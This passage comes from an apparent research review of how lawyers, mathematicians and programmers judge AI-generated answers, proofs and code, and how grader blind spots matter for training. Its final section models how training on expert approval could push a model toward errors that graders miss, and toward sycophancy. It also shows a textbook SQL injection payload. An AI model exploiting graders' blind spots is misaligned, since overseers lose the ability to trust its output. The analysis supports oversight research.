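People who didn't know the source preferred the chatbot's advice in both experiments, though by only about a quarter of a point in the second. When people knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant. But the evidence that showing the source changed people's preferences is weak (p = 0.04, Bayes factor about 1.6).

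In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell the chatbot's answers from the lawyers' better than chance. The preference for the chatbot's answers therefore doesn't seem to depend on the two being indistinguishable. But these people were looking for differences, and those in the first two experiments may not have been.

Schneiders and colleagues measured people's willingness to act on advice, not whether they could spot bad advice. In some of the answers, that would have been hard. For example, one question concerned a ticket issued under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot repeated the name and explained what the section supposedly prohibited. The lawyer assumed the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that instead.

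Another person wanted to build a metal fence, but the council insisted on plain timber. The chatbot cited sections of planning law and advised complying. The lawyer pointed out that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material except in places such as conservation areas. Both answers referred to legislation, so a layperson would have little reason to prefer the lawyer's.

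The lawyers' answers may not have been typical of paid advice. All three lawyers worked for free and kept their answers short, and one was on the research team. Both sources cited legislation, so the experiments can't show whether citations made the advice more convincing. None of the raters were lawyers.

### Separating the citation from the answer

Neither the court cases nor these experiments give lawyers and laypeople the same wrong answers. A study that did so would need to vary the correctness of the answer separately from the form of the citation. The Georgia ruling happens to supply the material for one question, whether someone who wins an appeal can recover attorney's fees under the state's statute:

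| Answer | Full citation | Source described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: no | *Kautter v. Kautter*, 286 Ga. 16 (2009) | "The Georgia Supreme Court said so in 2009" |
| Wrong: yes | *Johnson v. Johnson*, 285 Ga. 408 (2009) | "The Georgia Supreme Court said so in 2009" |

Each grader would see only one of the four versions and decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers would need many such questions and a test of what the lawyers already knew. They could then compare Georgia lawyers, lawyers from other fields and laypeople. Here is one possible result, with invented numbers:

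| Graders and version | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, source in words | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Lawyers, full citation | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| Laypeople, source in words | 40% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Laypeople, full citation | 35% | 26% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

In this example, full citations barely change how well either group tells right answers from wrong ones, but they make lawyers much more willing to accept an answer and laypeople only slightly more willing. The citations would so mislead lawyers more than laypeople, even though lawyers would still catch more wrong answers. That would not be enough to support the strong claim that experts accept some errors more often than novices do.

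The researchers could also let half of each group use a legal database, and add wrong answers that cite real but irrelevant cases. Laypeople with the database might catch invented cases nearly as often as lawyers, because they would only have to notice that a case was missing. They would probably do worse with the irrelevant cases, which they would have to read and understand. If so, checking would make up for a lack of legal knowledge only when the cases were invented.

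Lawyers who have read about these scandals may now distrust any citation from a chatbot, so a study run today could find a smaller effect than one run in 2023. The researchers would also need to keep invented citations fairly rare so that the lawyers didn't start looking up every case.

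## Mathematicians and students checking proofs

A grader has to follow the argument of a new proof to judge it, because nobody can look up whether it is correct the way a lawyer can look up a cited case. Proofs are still a good test of graders because their correctness can in principle be settled. A mathematician can rewrite a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step. But Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this takes enough resources to limit the size of a test, so most projects rely on people who read the proofs.

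Mathematics is also highly specialised. A number theorist who grades AI proofs may soon meet one from a neighbouring field she hasn't studied since graduate school. She might recognise the terms and follow most of the steps but be unable to check one or two. If knowledge protects graders, it matters how quickly that protection weakens for proofs like this, at the edge of their competence.

### What students and mathematicians look at

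Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Everyone read six short arguments on a screen, with no time limit, and decided whether each was a valid proof. Arguments 1 to 4 were attempted proofs that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Argument 5 was about the integral of 1/x, and argument 6 about prime numbers.

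| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear mistake | 12 | 9 |
| 2. Awkwardly written | 5 | 7 |
| 3. Leaves out a reason | 7 | 14 |
| 4. Clear mistake | 12 | 7 |
| 5. Leaves definitions unstated | 6 | 7 |
| 6. Clear mistake | 12 | 10 |

On the three arguments with clear mistakes, the mathematicians caught the mistake every time, while the students caught it in 26 of 54 readings (48%), about the rate expected from guessing. For example, 11 of the 18 students accepted Argument 4, which starts by assuming what it is supposed to prove, that n is a multiple of 3.

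Greater strictness doesn't seem to explain the mathematicians' advantage. Selden and Selden, who had used argument 2 in an earlier study, considered it a valid proof, and the two groups rejected it about equally often (42% of mathematicians and 39% of students). One valid argument is very little evidence, but the mathematicians caught invalid arguments much more often than the students did.

The eye movements suggest how the mathematicians did it. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulae in total, so the difference came from the mathematicians spending longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

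Argument 6 shows why those movements matter. It is a flawed proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The error is a statement halfway through that every number leaving a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that also does. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. The rest of the logic is sound, so to find the error, the reader has to stop at that sentence and ask why it should be true. Eight students accepted the argument.

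Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of argument 6 went from one line back to the line before and then returned, as someone might when looking for an unstated reason. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed a reason than for steps that didn't, while students did it 5.0 more times. Six of the eight steps needed a reason, so part of the gap could come from the mathematicians moving between lines more in general.

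The students' attention to formulae fits the earlier finding that a meaningless equation impressed people without mathematical training. Inglis and Alcock also cite a study by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks from their teacher, even when the algebra made no sense. But the time students spent looking at formulae doesn't show that they trusted them more. They also paused longer each time they looked at one, perhaps because they found formulae harder to read.

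The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so extra time can't explain much of the mathematicians' success. The mathematicians seem to have spent the time checking the links between statements, where the errors were.

One of the mathematicians said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. A developer who asks expert graders how they check answers may also get a sincere but inaccurate description.

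### Disagreements about what counts as a proof

The mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the other three arguments. The students were harder on Argument 3 than the mathematicians were. It starts from n² = 3x, rewrites this as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows from a theorem that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of the factors, but the argument doesn't mention the theorem.

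Selden and Selden counted argument 3 as invalid. By that standard, 78% of the students and 58% of the mathematicians caught the fault, as the strong version of the second view would predict. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the mathematicians who accepted the argument may not have missed anything.

An earlier study by Weber (2008), *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, makes this more likely. Weber gave the same argument to eight mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. All eight noticed the gap and knew enough to think of the theorem that fills it. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one wouldn't decide. Their disagreement was mostly about whether a student in an introductory course was entitled to use the theorem without saying so.

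Some of the other disagreements were about style. One of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians rejected argument 2 because it had the ingredients of a proof in the wrong order, and one of Weber's rejected the same argument because its opening lines were awkward. If the question is only whether the logic holds, awkward writing is a surface cue that leads experts to reject sound work. A chatbot's well-organised proof would not be rejected for this reason, whether or not it was correct.

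Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations for disagreements like these. Some mathematicians may have spotted problems that others missed, in which case they should quickly agree once they discuss the proof. Or they may have different standards for how much a proof can leave out, in which case discussion may not help. A developer can reduce disagreements of the second kind by telling graders which theorems and definitions a proof may take for granted. Without such a rule, whether a rejection counts as correct can depend on which grader's standard is used.

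### Mathematicians outside their own field

Weber's eight participants were all active researchers, but none specialised in number theory, the subject of every argument they read. His study is therefore a test of grading just outside the grader's specialty, though a modest one, because three participants used number theory in their research and the harder arguments were only at the level of an advanced undergraduate course.

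One of these, argument e, was a valid proof from a published journal article. Four of the eight participants accepted it. The other four couldn't tell whether one of its steps was justified, so three gave no verdict and one called it "probably valid". A grading task that allowed only "correct" or "incorrect" would have made those four guess. But each participant had only 45 minutes for up to four such arguments, and with more time some of them might have worked out whether the step was justified.

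Weber also recorded 77 cases in which the mathematicians accepted a step they had at first been unsure of. They worked out something close to a full proof in 15 of these cases, gave a looser argument from the properties of the numbers involved in 33, and relied on examples alone in 19. One mathematician accepted a claim about every even power of 3 after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim was true, but a false one that happened to hold for 3² would have passed the same check.

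Two of the mathematicians described opposite reactions to unfamiliar fields. One said he had good intuition in his own field, but in number theory he had to "go through the argument and check every step logically". The other said that if a proof in an unfamiliar field was in print, his "inclination would probably be just to believe it". Leaving their speciality would make one stricter and the other more lenient, so an average over many graders could hide both changes.

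They didn't always check proofs the way they said they did. The mathematician who claimed to check every step logically had just accepted a step in argument e after trying five examples and noticing a pattern. He explained that examples were easier to use in number theory than in topology.

Six of the eight also said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. One usually assumed that a strange step in a student's work was nonsense, but would look deeper if a colleague had written it. A modern chatbot's proof reads more like a colleague's than a student's, so graders like him might try hard to justify a step that has no justification. This is a guess, since Weber's study is from 2008 and involved no AI.

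### Rejecting a proof because of an unfamiliar theorem

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on AI proofs. The researchers collected research-level problems from mathematicians, 77 by the 2026 version, and had AI systems write full proofs using web search and mathematical software. Each problem's author graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, giving 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution.

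To check how reliable the grading was, the researchers had several people independently grade answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders. The two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. But two people choosing among the four scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

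The graders agreed much more about whether the final result was right (93.7%) than about whether the logic was faulty (66.7%). Graders can often compare a final result with the author's solution, but they have no answer key for the steps of a new argument.

The researchers examined the disagreements and found that the second grader had sometimes rejected a correct solution because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. A study that gave graders only flawed proofs would miss these false rejections, and might even make these graders look vigilant.

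Suppose that 100 AI proofs each depend on a theorem the grader has never heard of, and are otherwise sound. In 70 of them the theorem exists and applies, and in 30 it doesn't. A grader who rejects whatever she can't verify catches all 30 bad proofs but also rejects all 70 good ones. A grader who trusts the citation passes all 100. Neither can tell a good citation from a bad one, so both have a d′ of zero and differ only in their thresholds.

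With a search engine, a grader might confirm in a few minutes that a theorem exists, but they must also understand its conditions to know whether it applies. Similarly, a layperson with a legal database would still struggle to recognize that a real case was irrelevant.

Trusting the citation is risky because of the kind of mistakes models make. Schmitt and colleagues found that an AI proof typically contains one false claim or unjustified assumption that makes the problem much easier to solve. It is often worded confidently, for instance as a claim that a "well-known result" implies the key step. A specialist may know that no such result exists, but a mathematician from a neighboring field is used to hearing about well-known results that she doesn't know.

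Expertise protects a grader less when errors are concentrated in the steps she doesn't understand. In an invented example, a proof has ten steps and one error. The grader spots 95% of errors in the eight steps she understands and takes the other two steps on trust. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, she will catch it 76% of the time. If it is in one of the two unfamiliar steps half the time, her catch rate falls to 47.5%, although she still understands 80% of the proof. A grader could feel comfortable with nearly everything she reads and still miss most of the errors.

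Several models also sometimes took the same unjustified shortcut. A grader unsure about a step might be reassured to see it in three answers, even though all three contained the same mistake.

Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer false rejections from their main graders, because people know the literature around their own questions best. That is reasonable, but someone who writes a question isn't necessarily an expert on every way of answering it, and a model can use an approach they didn't expect. One grader admitted, "I was not familiar with the correct solution from the models", and added that the solution was relatively fundamental.

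The study doesn't report how many of the disagreements came from unfamiliar theorems, or how often second graders were too generous instead. The researchers could partly answer this from existing data by reporting whether the second graders mostly scored lower or higher than the authors.

### OpenAI's attempt at problem 2

The First Proof project produced a well-documented case of the opposite mistake. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions that they had answered themselves, and kept the answers encrypted so that no AI system could have seen them. The questions came out on 5 February 2026 and the answers on 13 February, according to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*.

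OpenAI released its own attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist thought that six were probably correct, according to Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026). The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) gives the original list, which included problem 2. By 20 February the company had changed its mind about that problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five attempts with a high chance of being correct (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and says that the attempt at problem 2 now appears to be wrong, crediting the official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community.

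OpenAI doesn't say what the error was or who found it. The official commentary, *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026), probably didn't identify it directly, because it discussed answers obtained from publicly available AI systems before the questions came out, whereas OpenAI had used an unreleased model. The project's mathematicians also gave their own solutions, and wrote that they hoped the discussion would help readers "with the relevant domain expertise" to assess such answers. Presumably someone used the commentary to reassess OpenAI's proof, which is easier than judging the proof without a solution to compare it with.

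It isn't clear that a lack of specialists caused the error. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of the team, and the attempts at both were still on the list after the correction. But so were the attempts at 5, 9 and 10, and Lee didn't say how well the team knew the field of problem 2. OpenAI also had feedback from experts outside the team.

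Other explanations are possible. The company had a stake in the result, and peer reviewers find fewer errors in a paper when they like its conclusion. For some problems, the team also had people choose the best of several attempts to present. This is a sensible way to find a correct attempt if there is one, but if all of them are wrong, it will tend to select the one that looks most correct to the people choosing.

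The second round, in spring 2026, was more formal. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, testing OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic groups had built for mathematics. According to Harvard FAS, they considered human referees essential, partly because AI systems can take unconventional routes to a solution. The IMProofBench author faced the same difficulty, since a referee who knows the problem's field may not know the field that the proof borrows from.

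In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes a plan for experts to meet in one place for two days to referee the proofs. They would give the same verdicts as a journal: acceptance without changes, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. Minor revisions would mean that a proof was essentially correct but needed tidying, so a referee wouldn't have to fail a sound argument for its style. The rules also required correct and complete citations, which might have made it easier for referees to look up theorems they didn't recognise.

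Scientific American reports that six or seven of the ten problems received an essentially correct answer from at least one AI system, though people had to sift through a great deal of worthless material the systems also produced. This count uses the best answer to each problem, so it measures what the systems could do, not how often the referees were wrong.

### Correct terms without understanding

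Mathematicians have had good reason to treat precise terminology as a sign of understanding, because learning to use a field's notation correctly normally takes months of working through its papers. Someone who has done that has probably understood some of the material.

An observation by Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, weakens this inference. She told Nature that several AI solutions to one problem in the second round copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper on a similar problem, "reusing precise notations and terminology", but never cited it. The terminology was correct because it came from people who understood the subject. A referee who didn't know the paper could easily have credited the terminology to the model.

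Williams complained about the missing citations, and she didn't say that the terminology had fooled anyone. Several models had solved the problem by adapting the earlier method. Her account shows that an AI system can get its terms from a source rather than from understanding the subject, but it doesn't show that such proofs are usually wrong.

A cue stops being useful when wrong answers have it as often as right ones. In the earlier example of 100 dosing answers, an answer with correct terms had an 86% chance of being right. Suppose a better writer, human or machine, uses the terms correctly in 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12. An answer with correct terms now has an 80% chance of being right (72 of 90), and so does one without them (8 of 10). A grader who still trusts an answer more because its terms are correct is now mistaken.

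There is some evidence that AI proofs have reached this stage in certain fields. In analysis, Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs that were well structured and plausible but had a few subtle, fatal gaps. Some confused pointwise convergence with uniform convergence. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if it approaches its limit at each point, possibly much more slowly at some points than at others. It converges uniformly if one rate works for all the points. A proof can use the vocabulary of convergence fluently and still fail because it establishes only pointwise convergence where it needs uniform convergence.

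The human experts caught these gaps, though they may have missed others that no one has found. Two of the seven AI graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro didn't. If better proofs contained more notation, its scores should have risen too, so the other two were probably responding to appearance.

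### Matching graders to problems

Developers can try to avoid giving graders problems at the limit of their knowledge by matching problems to each grader's speciality. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 graders with at least PhD-level coursework and gave them problems only from fields in which they had published. The graders spent more than 1,000 hours in total on about 1,300 proofs, or around 45 minutes per proof. The problems came from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, so someone who had published in combinatorics probably knew enough combinatorics to check the proofs in that field.

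Research problems require a closer match between the grader's expertise and the question. Two mathematicians can both publish in algebraic geometry and know few of the same theorems. IMProofBench has question writers grade the answers to their own questions, which is about as close as a match can be. But the writer is usually the only grader, so nobody else can notice if they have misunderstood something or are slow to accept an approach unlike their own. Finding two more graders, as QEDBench did, is harder when only a handful of people understand the question.

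A panel only helps if its members know different things or check different steps. If two additional graders fail to recognise a real theorem, they will outvote the author who knows it. It would be better to have graders explain why they rejected a proof. Their explanations would separate rejections based on an unfamiliar theorem, which should be looked up, from those based on a real gap, such as a condition that the theorem needs but the proof hasn't established.

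Matching graders to a proof's field also affects what they expect it to spell out. Most specialists in complex analysis accept certain standard steps without a derivation. Gonzalez and colleagues found that some AI graders scored proofs in that field about 0.15 lower on average than human experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because they penalised proofs for leaving such steps out. In combinatorics, some of the project's AI graders were too generous, by up to 0.36. A human grader from another field might also mistake a standard shortcut for a gap and reject it, but the project had no such graders to test this.

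For the same reason, QEDBench can't show how much matching improved its grades. Researchers could find out by giving the same AI proofs, some correct and some with a planted error, to each question's author, a mathematician in the same field and one in a neighbouring field. Half of the graders would be allowed to search the literature. If searching closed most of the gap in accuracy between the question authors and the other graders, developers could rely on a wider group of mathematicians and give them more time.

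Until someone runs that experiment, graders could mark the steps they took on trust. Half of Weber's mathematicians knew which step of argument e they couldn't settle. A single score doesn't show this, but a developer who knew it could send only that step to a number theorist instead of paying one to read the whole proof.

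## Programmers looking for faults in code

A programmer can often check code by running it, while a mathematician who can't settle a step in a proof needs help from someone who can. This makes programming a good field for testing whether experience itself helps graders find faults, or only the checks that experienced people run. If only the checks matter, a beginner who ran the same ones would find the same faults.

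### A function that works and isn't safe

Programmers can know a language, such as Python. They can know a codebase, meaning the particular body of code that a company or project maintains. And they can know a class of fault, such as a type of security flaw. Someone can be strong in one of these and weak in another. This invented Python function looks up a patient's dose by name:

```python
def find_dose(db, name):
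    query = f"SELECT dose FROM patients WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A reviewer who knows Python well will see nothing wrong with the code. The second line puts the name into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and the third returns every matching row. If she runs it with the name Smith, she gets Smith's dose.

But suppose an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` where the name should go. The query now asks for every patient whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is everybody, so the function returns the whole hospital's doses. Programmers call this SQL injection, because the database treats something a user typed as part of a command. The safe version keeps the name separate from the command:

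```python
db.execute("SELECT dose FROM patients WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Running the original function exposes the flaw only if the reviewer chooses the right input. A reviewer who knows about SQL injection will try a quotation mark almost automatically, but one who doesn't might still find the problem by chance when testing the name O'Brien, because its apostrophe breaks the query. A reviewer who knows the codebase can tell whether an attacker can reach the function at all. If the name always comes from a fixed list inside the hospital's own software, the flaw is less urgent.

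In a dissertation on how people find security flaws, Votipka observed that experts and non-experts search in the same way but differ in the variety of security problems they have seen. This suggests that much of the experts' advantage comes from knowing different kinds of security flaws. A developer could have written Python for 15 years without learning them.

### Thirty developers and seven flaws

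For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known security flaws of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs code that an attacker has typed into it. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

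None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. The BMJ's reviewers had done similarly badly at finding errors planted in manuscripts.

Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist, as we'd expect if they differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw. The experiment tested reading code by hand, and experience might help more when reviewers can run the code on inputs they choose.

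### Checking ChatGPT's answers by running them

An early study of chatbot answers did let people run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The model was GPT-3.5, so that figure is out of date, but the way people judged the answers still matters.

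Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers to the same questions. They each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer. They could search the web, except for Stack Overflow, and all tested code from at least one answer. They still overlooked 39% of the wrong answers.

Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected correct answers. Participants rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's), so they weren't judging at random. But they preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

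When the researchers asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The study found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they overlooked a wrong answer, so the data don't clearly support blaming lack of expertise. This isn't strong evidence against it either, because a study of 12 people could easily have missed a moderate effect, and participants rated their own familiarity. They could also skip questions on topics they didn't know, which removed some of the cases where lack of knowledge should have hurt most.

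Running code also reveals some faults more easily than others. Only 2% of the code errors in ChatGPT's answers were syntax errors, which running the code would have revealed immediately. Another 48% were logic errors. Code with a logic error often runs and gives a plausible result, so the programmer has to know what the result should have been to notice the error.

### Assertions that pass the obvious tests

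*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent comparison. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a given condition. Language models can write assertions to help people check other code, but this only works if people can tell when an assertion is wrong.

The researchers showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an assertion that an older GPT model had written. About two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. The participants spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question. The survey presented the code as text, and the paper doesn't describe anyone running it.

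The programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33, so they were poor at telling wrong assertions from correct ones and leaned towards accepting. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy depended on experience, proficiency in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models. This is some evidence against the view that knowledge protects graders, because the participants were reading Python. But the analysis was exploratory, and the paper doesn't report separately how often novices and experts caught faults. The analysis could have missed an advantage of a few percentage points.

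People's accuracy on correct and wrong assertions differed most for `common`, a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. Of the people who saw a correct assertion for it, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one caught the mistake. These percentages are rough, because about 14 people judged each assertion on average. The wrong assertion rebuilds the answer from the first list but doesn't remove repeats. If the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion checks for [1, 1] and raises an error.

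The function's description includes two examples, and the wrong assertion passes both because neither has a repeated item in its first list. A programmer who ran them would have become more confident in a faulty line. A third example with a repeated item would have exposed the fault in seconds, but the programmer would have had to come up with that example.

People who caught a wrong assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. This difference could support the view that checking matters more, but those who caught the error may have spent the extra time after noticing it. When ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the task, they called an assertion wrong 29 times. In 18 of those cases they worked through an input that would make it fail, and in 14 of the 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. So the check often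 depended on a suspicion, which knowledge may produce.

The same sessions do suggest that checking an answer in some way is better than not checking it. These ten people relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements and got seven of those wrong, compared with four of the other 38. But they may have fallen back on intuition when an assertion was hard, in which case intuition didn't cause the errors.

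### Comments that sway experts too

Programmers add comments, notes in ordinary language, to explain code to other people. The computer ignores them, so a comment can reassure a reader without making the code better. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers answer questions testing their expertise and try a programming problem alone. They then gave the programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions, with or without comments, and measured how closely their final code resembled the AI's.

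Li and colleagues found that comments affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their level of expertise. This is one of the few programming experiments with both a real surface cue and a test of knowledge, and its result fits neither the view that experts are protected nor the view that different cues fool them. But the study measured how much code people copied, not whether they accepted errors, and an expert who copies a well-commented solution after checking it hasn't been fooled.

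In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, comments didn't improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with comments that left out part of what an assertion required than with exact comments. People who saw the incomplete comments were also more confident than those who saw no comment.

### Experience when developers use an assistant

In most other recent studies, developers write code with an AI assistant instead of grading finished code. The results are relevant because the developers have to judge the assistant's suggestions, but a poor final program could come from their own mistakes as well as from suggestions they wrongly accepted.

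The largest of these studies gives the clearest sign that experience helps. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers to build part of a web application, either with Google's Gemini or without any AI. They scored each working program on five security points, such as safe password storage and protection against SQL injection. About five more years of programming experience went with 43% higher odds of passing each point according to the paper's text, but 23% according to its table of results. If a developer with average experience passes 30% of the points, the more experienced one would pass 38% by the first figure or about 35% by the second.

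Security experience made no significant difference. Developers who reported some averaged 1.95 points out of 5, and those who reported none averaged 2.20. But the measure was very broad. A single course or some spare-time work counted as security experience, so reporting it doesn't show that a developer knew about the five faults in the task. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that knowing the class of fault is what matters.

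Jost and colleagues had asked everyone to pay attention to security. Only 7–21% of the programs in each group were open to SQL injection, but 93–96% were open to cross-site request forgery. Part of the reason may be that protection against forged requests takes extra code, and when that code is missing, there is no faulty line for a reviewer to spot.

Smaller studies mostly find little benefit from years of experience:

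- *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers, and how long they had worked before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure their code was (*From Preventive to Reactive* calls years of experience a "limited proxy").
- None of the 44 professional developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) produced a fully secure program, with or without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but few explicitly considered it while using the assistant.
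- In a survey for *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), neither a background in security nor years of experience seemed to be enough for developers to recognise insecure suggestions. The paper suggests that they need both, although it relies on what developers said about themselves.

In the debugging experiment *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved more problems with a language model's help, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. This doesn't show which group judges suggestions better, because the experienced programmers may have followed bad suggestions or just lost time reading them.

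There is even less evidence on knowledge of a codebase. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that developers generally preferred to have an AI system review code first, but this depended on how well they knew the codebase. The study reports their preferences, which may not match what helped them find faults.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

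In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether asking code reviewers to focus on security helps them find a vulnerability. Of the 150 participants, 71% had at least three years of professional experience. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Taken literally, this means that at most one in eight found it without being asked. The size of the effect suggests that many of the reviewers who missed it knew enough to find it. A security checklist produced no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaw in the code.

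The request didn't teach anyone what the flaw looked like, so many of these reviewers must already have known enough to find it but not thought to look. This strongly supports the view that checking matters more, and also the weaker claim that experts miss errors they could have caught. But the eightfold figure covers only the real flaw, so part of the gain may come from reviewers applying a stricter threshold.

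Even programmers who are asked to look for a flaw can miss it. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with 146 developers, who often missed a well-known and easily detected flaw. A good share found it once they knew that the code contained one, but many still couldn't find it unless the code made a familiar kind of attack visible.

On balance, the programming studies suggest that checking matters more than years of experience, which predicted little in most of them. A one-sentence instruction about security, by contrast, made a very large difference. But checking also takes knowledge, because a reviewer has to know, or be told, which input might break the code. Jost and colleagues gave their developers a similar security instruction, and nearly all of them still left out the protection against forged requests.

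Code makes it unusually easy for specialists to pass on their knowledge of flaws. Once a security specialist has written a test that enters `' OR '1'='1` as a patient's name, a beginner or a machine can run it on every new version of the function. The beginner will then catch that flaw as reliably as the specialist, but will still miss flaws that nobody has written a test for. A model trained to pass the graders' tests might still write code with those untested flaws.

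## Training a model against expert graders

Most of the experts described so far judged answers from models that had not been trained on their verdicts. Training on those verdicts makes a model write more answers like the ones experts accept. Experts seem to miss some kinds of error much more often than others, just as readers of the ark question miss Moses and notice Nixon, so a model trained on their approval could end up making mostly the errors they miss. Training would do little harm if experts missed errors purely at random.

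The three views lead to different predictions here too. If expertise protects graders from surface cues, a model trained on expert grades should simply make fewer errors. If experts are fooled by different cues, its remaining errors should be unusually hard for experts to catch. If checking matters most, that problem should shrink once graders compare each answer with a source.

### How accepted errors spread

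Suppose a chatbot makes two kinds of dosing error. The first is a dose that looks wrong to anyone in the field, such as 400 mg of enoxaparin. The second is a dose calculated with the right clearance formula but the wrong creatinine value. Novices can't check either, and accept each 60% of the time. Experts accept the first 10% of the time and the second 40%, so they are more vulnerable to the second, though they still reject it more often than not.

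At the start, 80% of the wrong answers are A and 20% are B. In each round of training, each kind becomes more or less common in proportion to how often graders accept it. In the first round, out of 100 wrong answers, experts accept 8 of the 80 As and 8 of the 20 Bs. Half of the accepted wrong answers are B, so half of the wrong answers in the next round are B.

| Round | B's share of wrong answers, trained on experts | Wrong answers experts accept | B's share, trained on novices | Wrong answers novices accept |
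|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 16% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 34% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 38% | 20% | 60% |

The experts' false acceptance rate rises towards 40%, their rate for B alone, and can't go higher. Novices stay at 60% because they accept both kinds of error equally often. Experts remain the better graders throughout, but their lead shrinks from 44 points towards 20. The example assumes only the weak version of the second view, since these experts do better than novices on both kinds.

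Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of this step. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgements.) Their subject is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the argument covers any unwanted feature. In an idealised version of training, each answer's probability grows or shrinks by a weight that depends on its reward. If b is B's share of the wrong answers, then:

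change in b = b × (1 − b) × (average weight of B − average weight of A) ÷ average weight of all wrong answers

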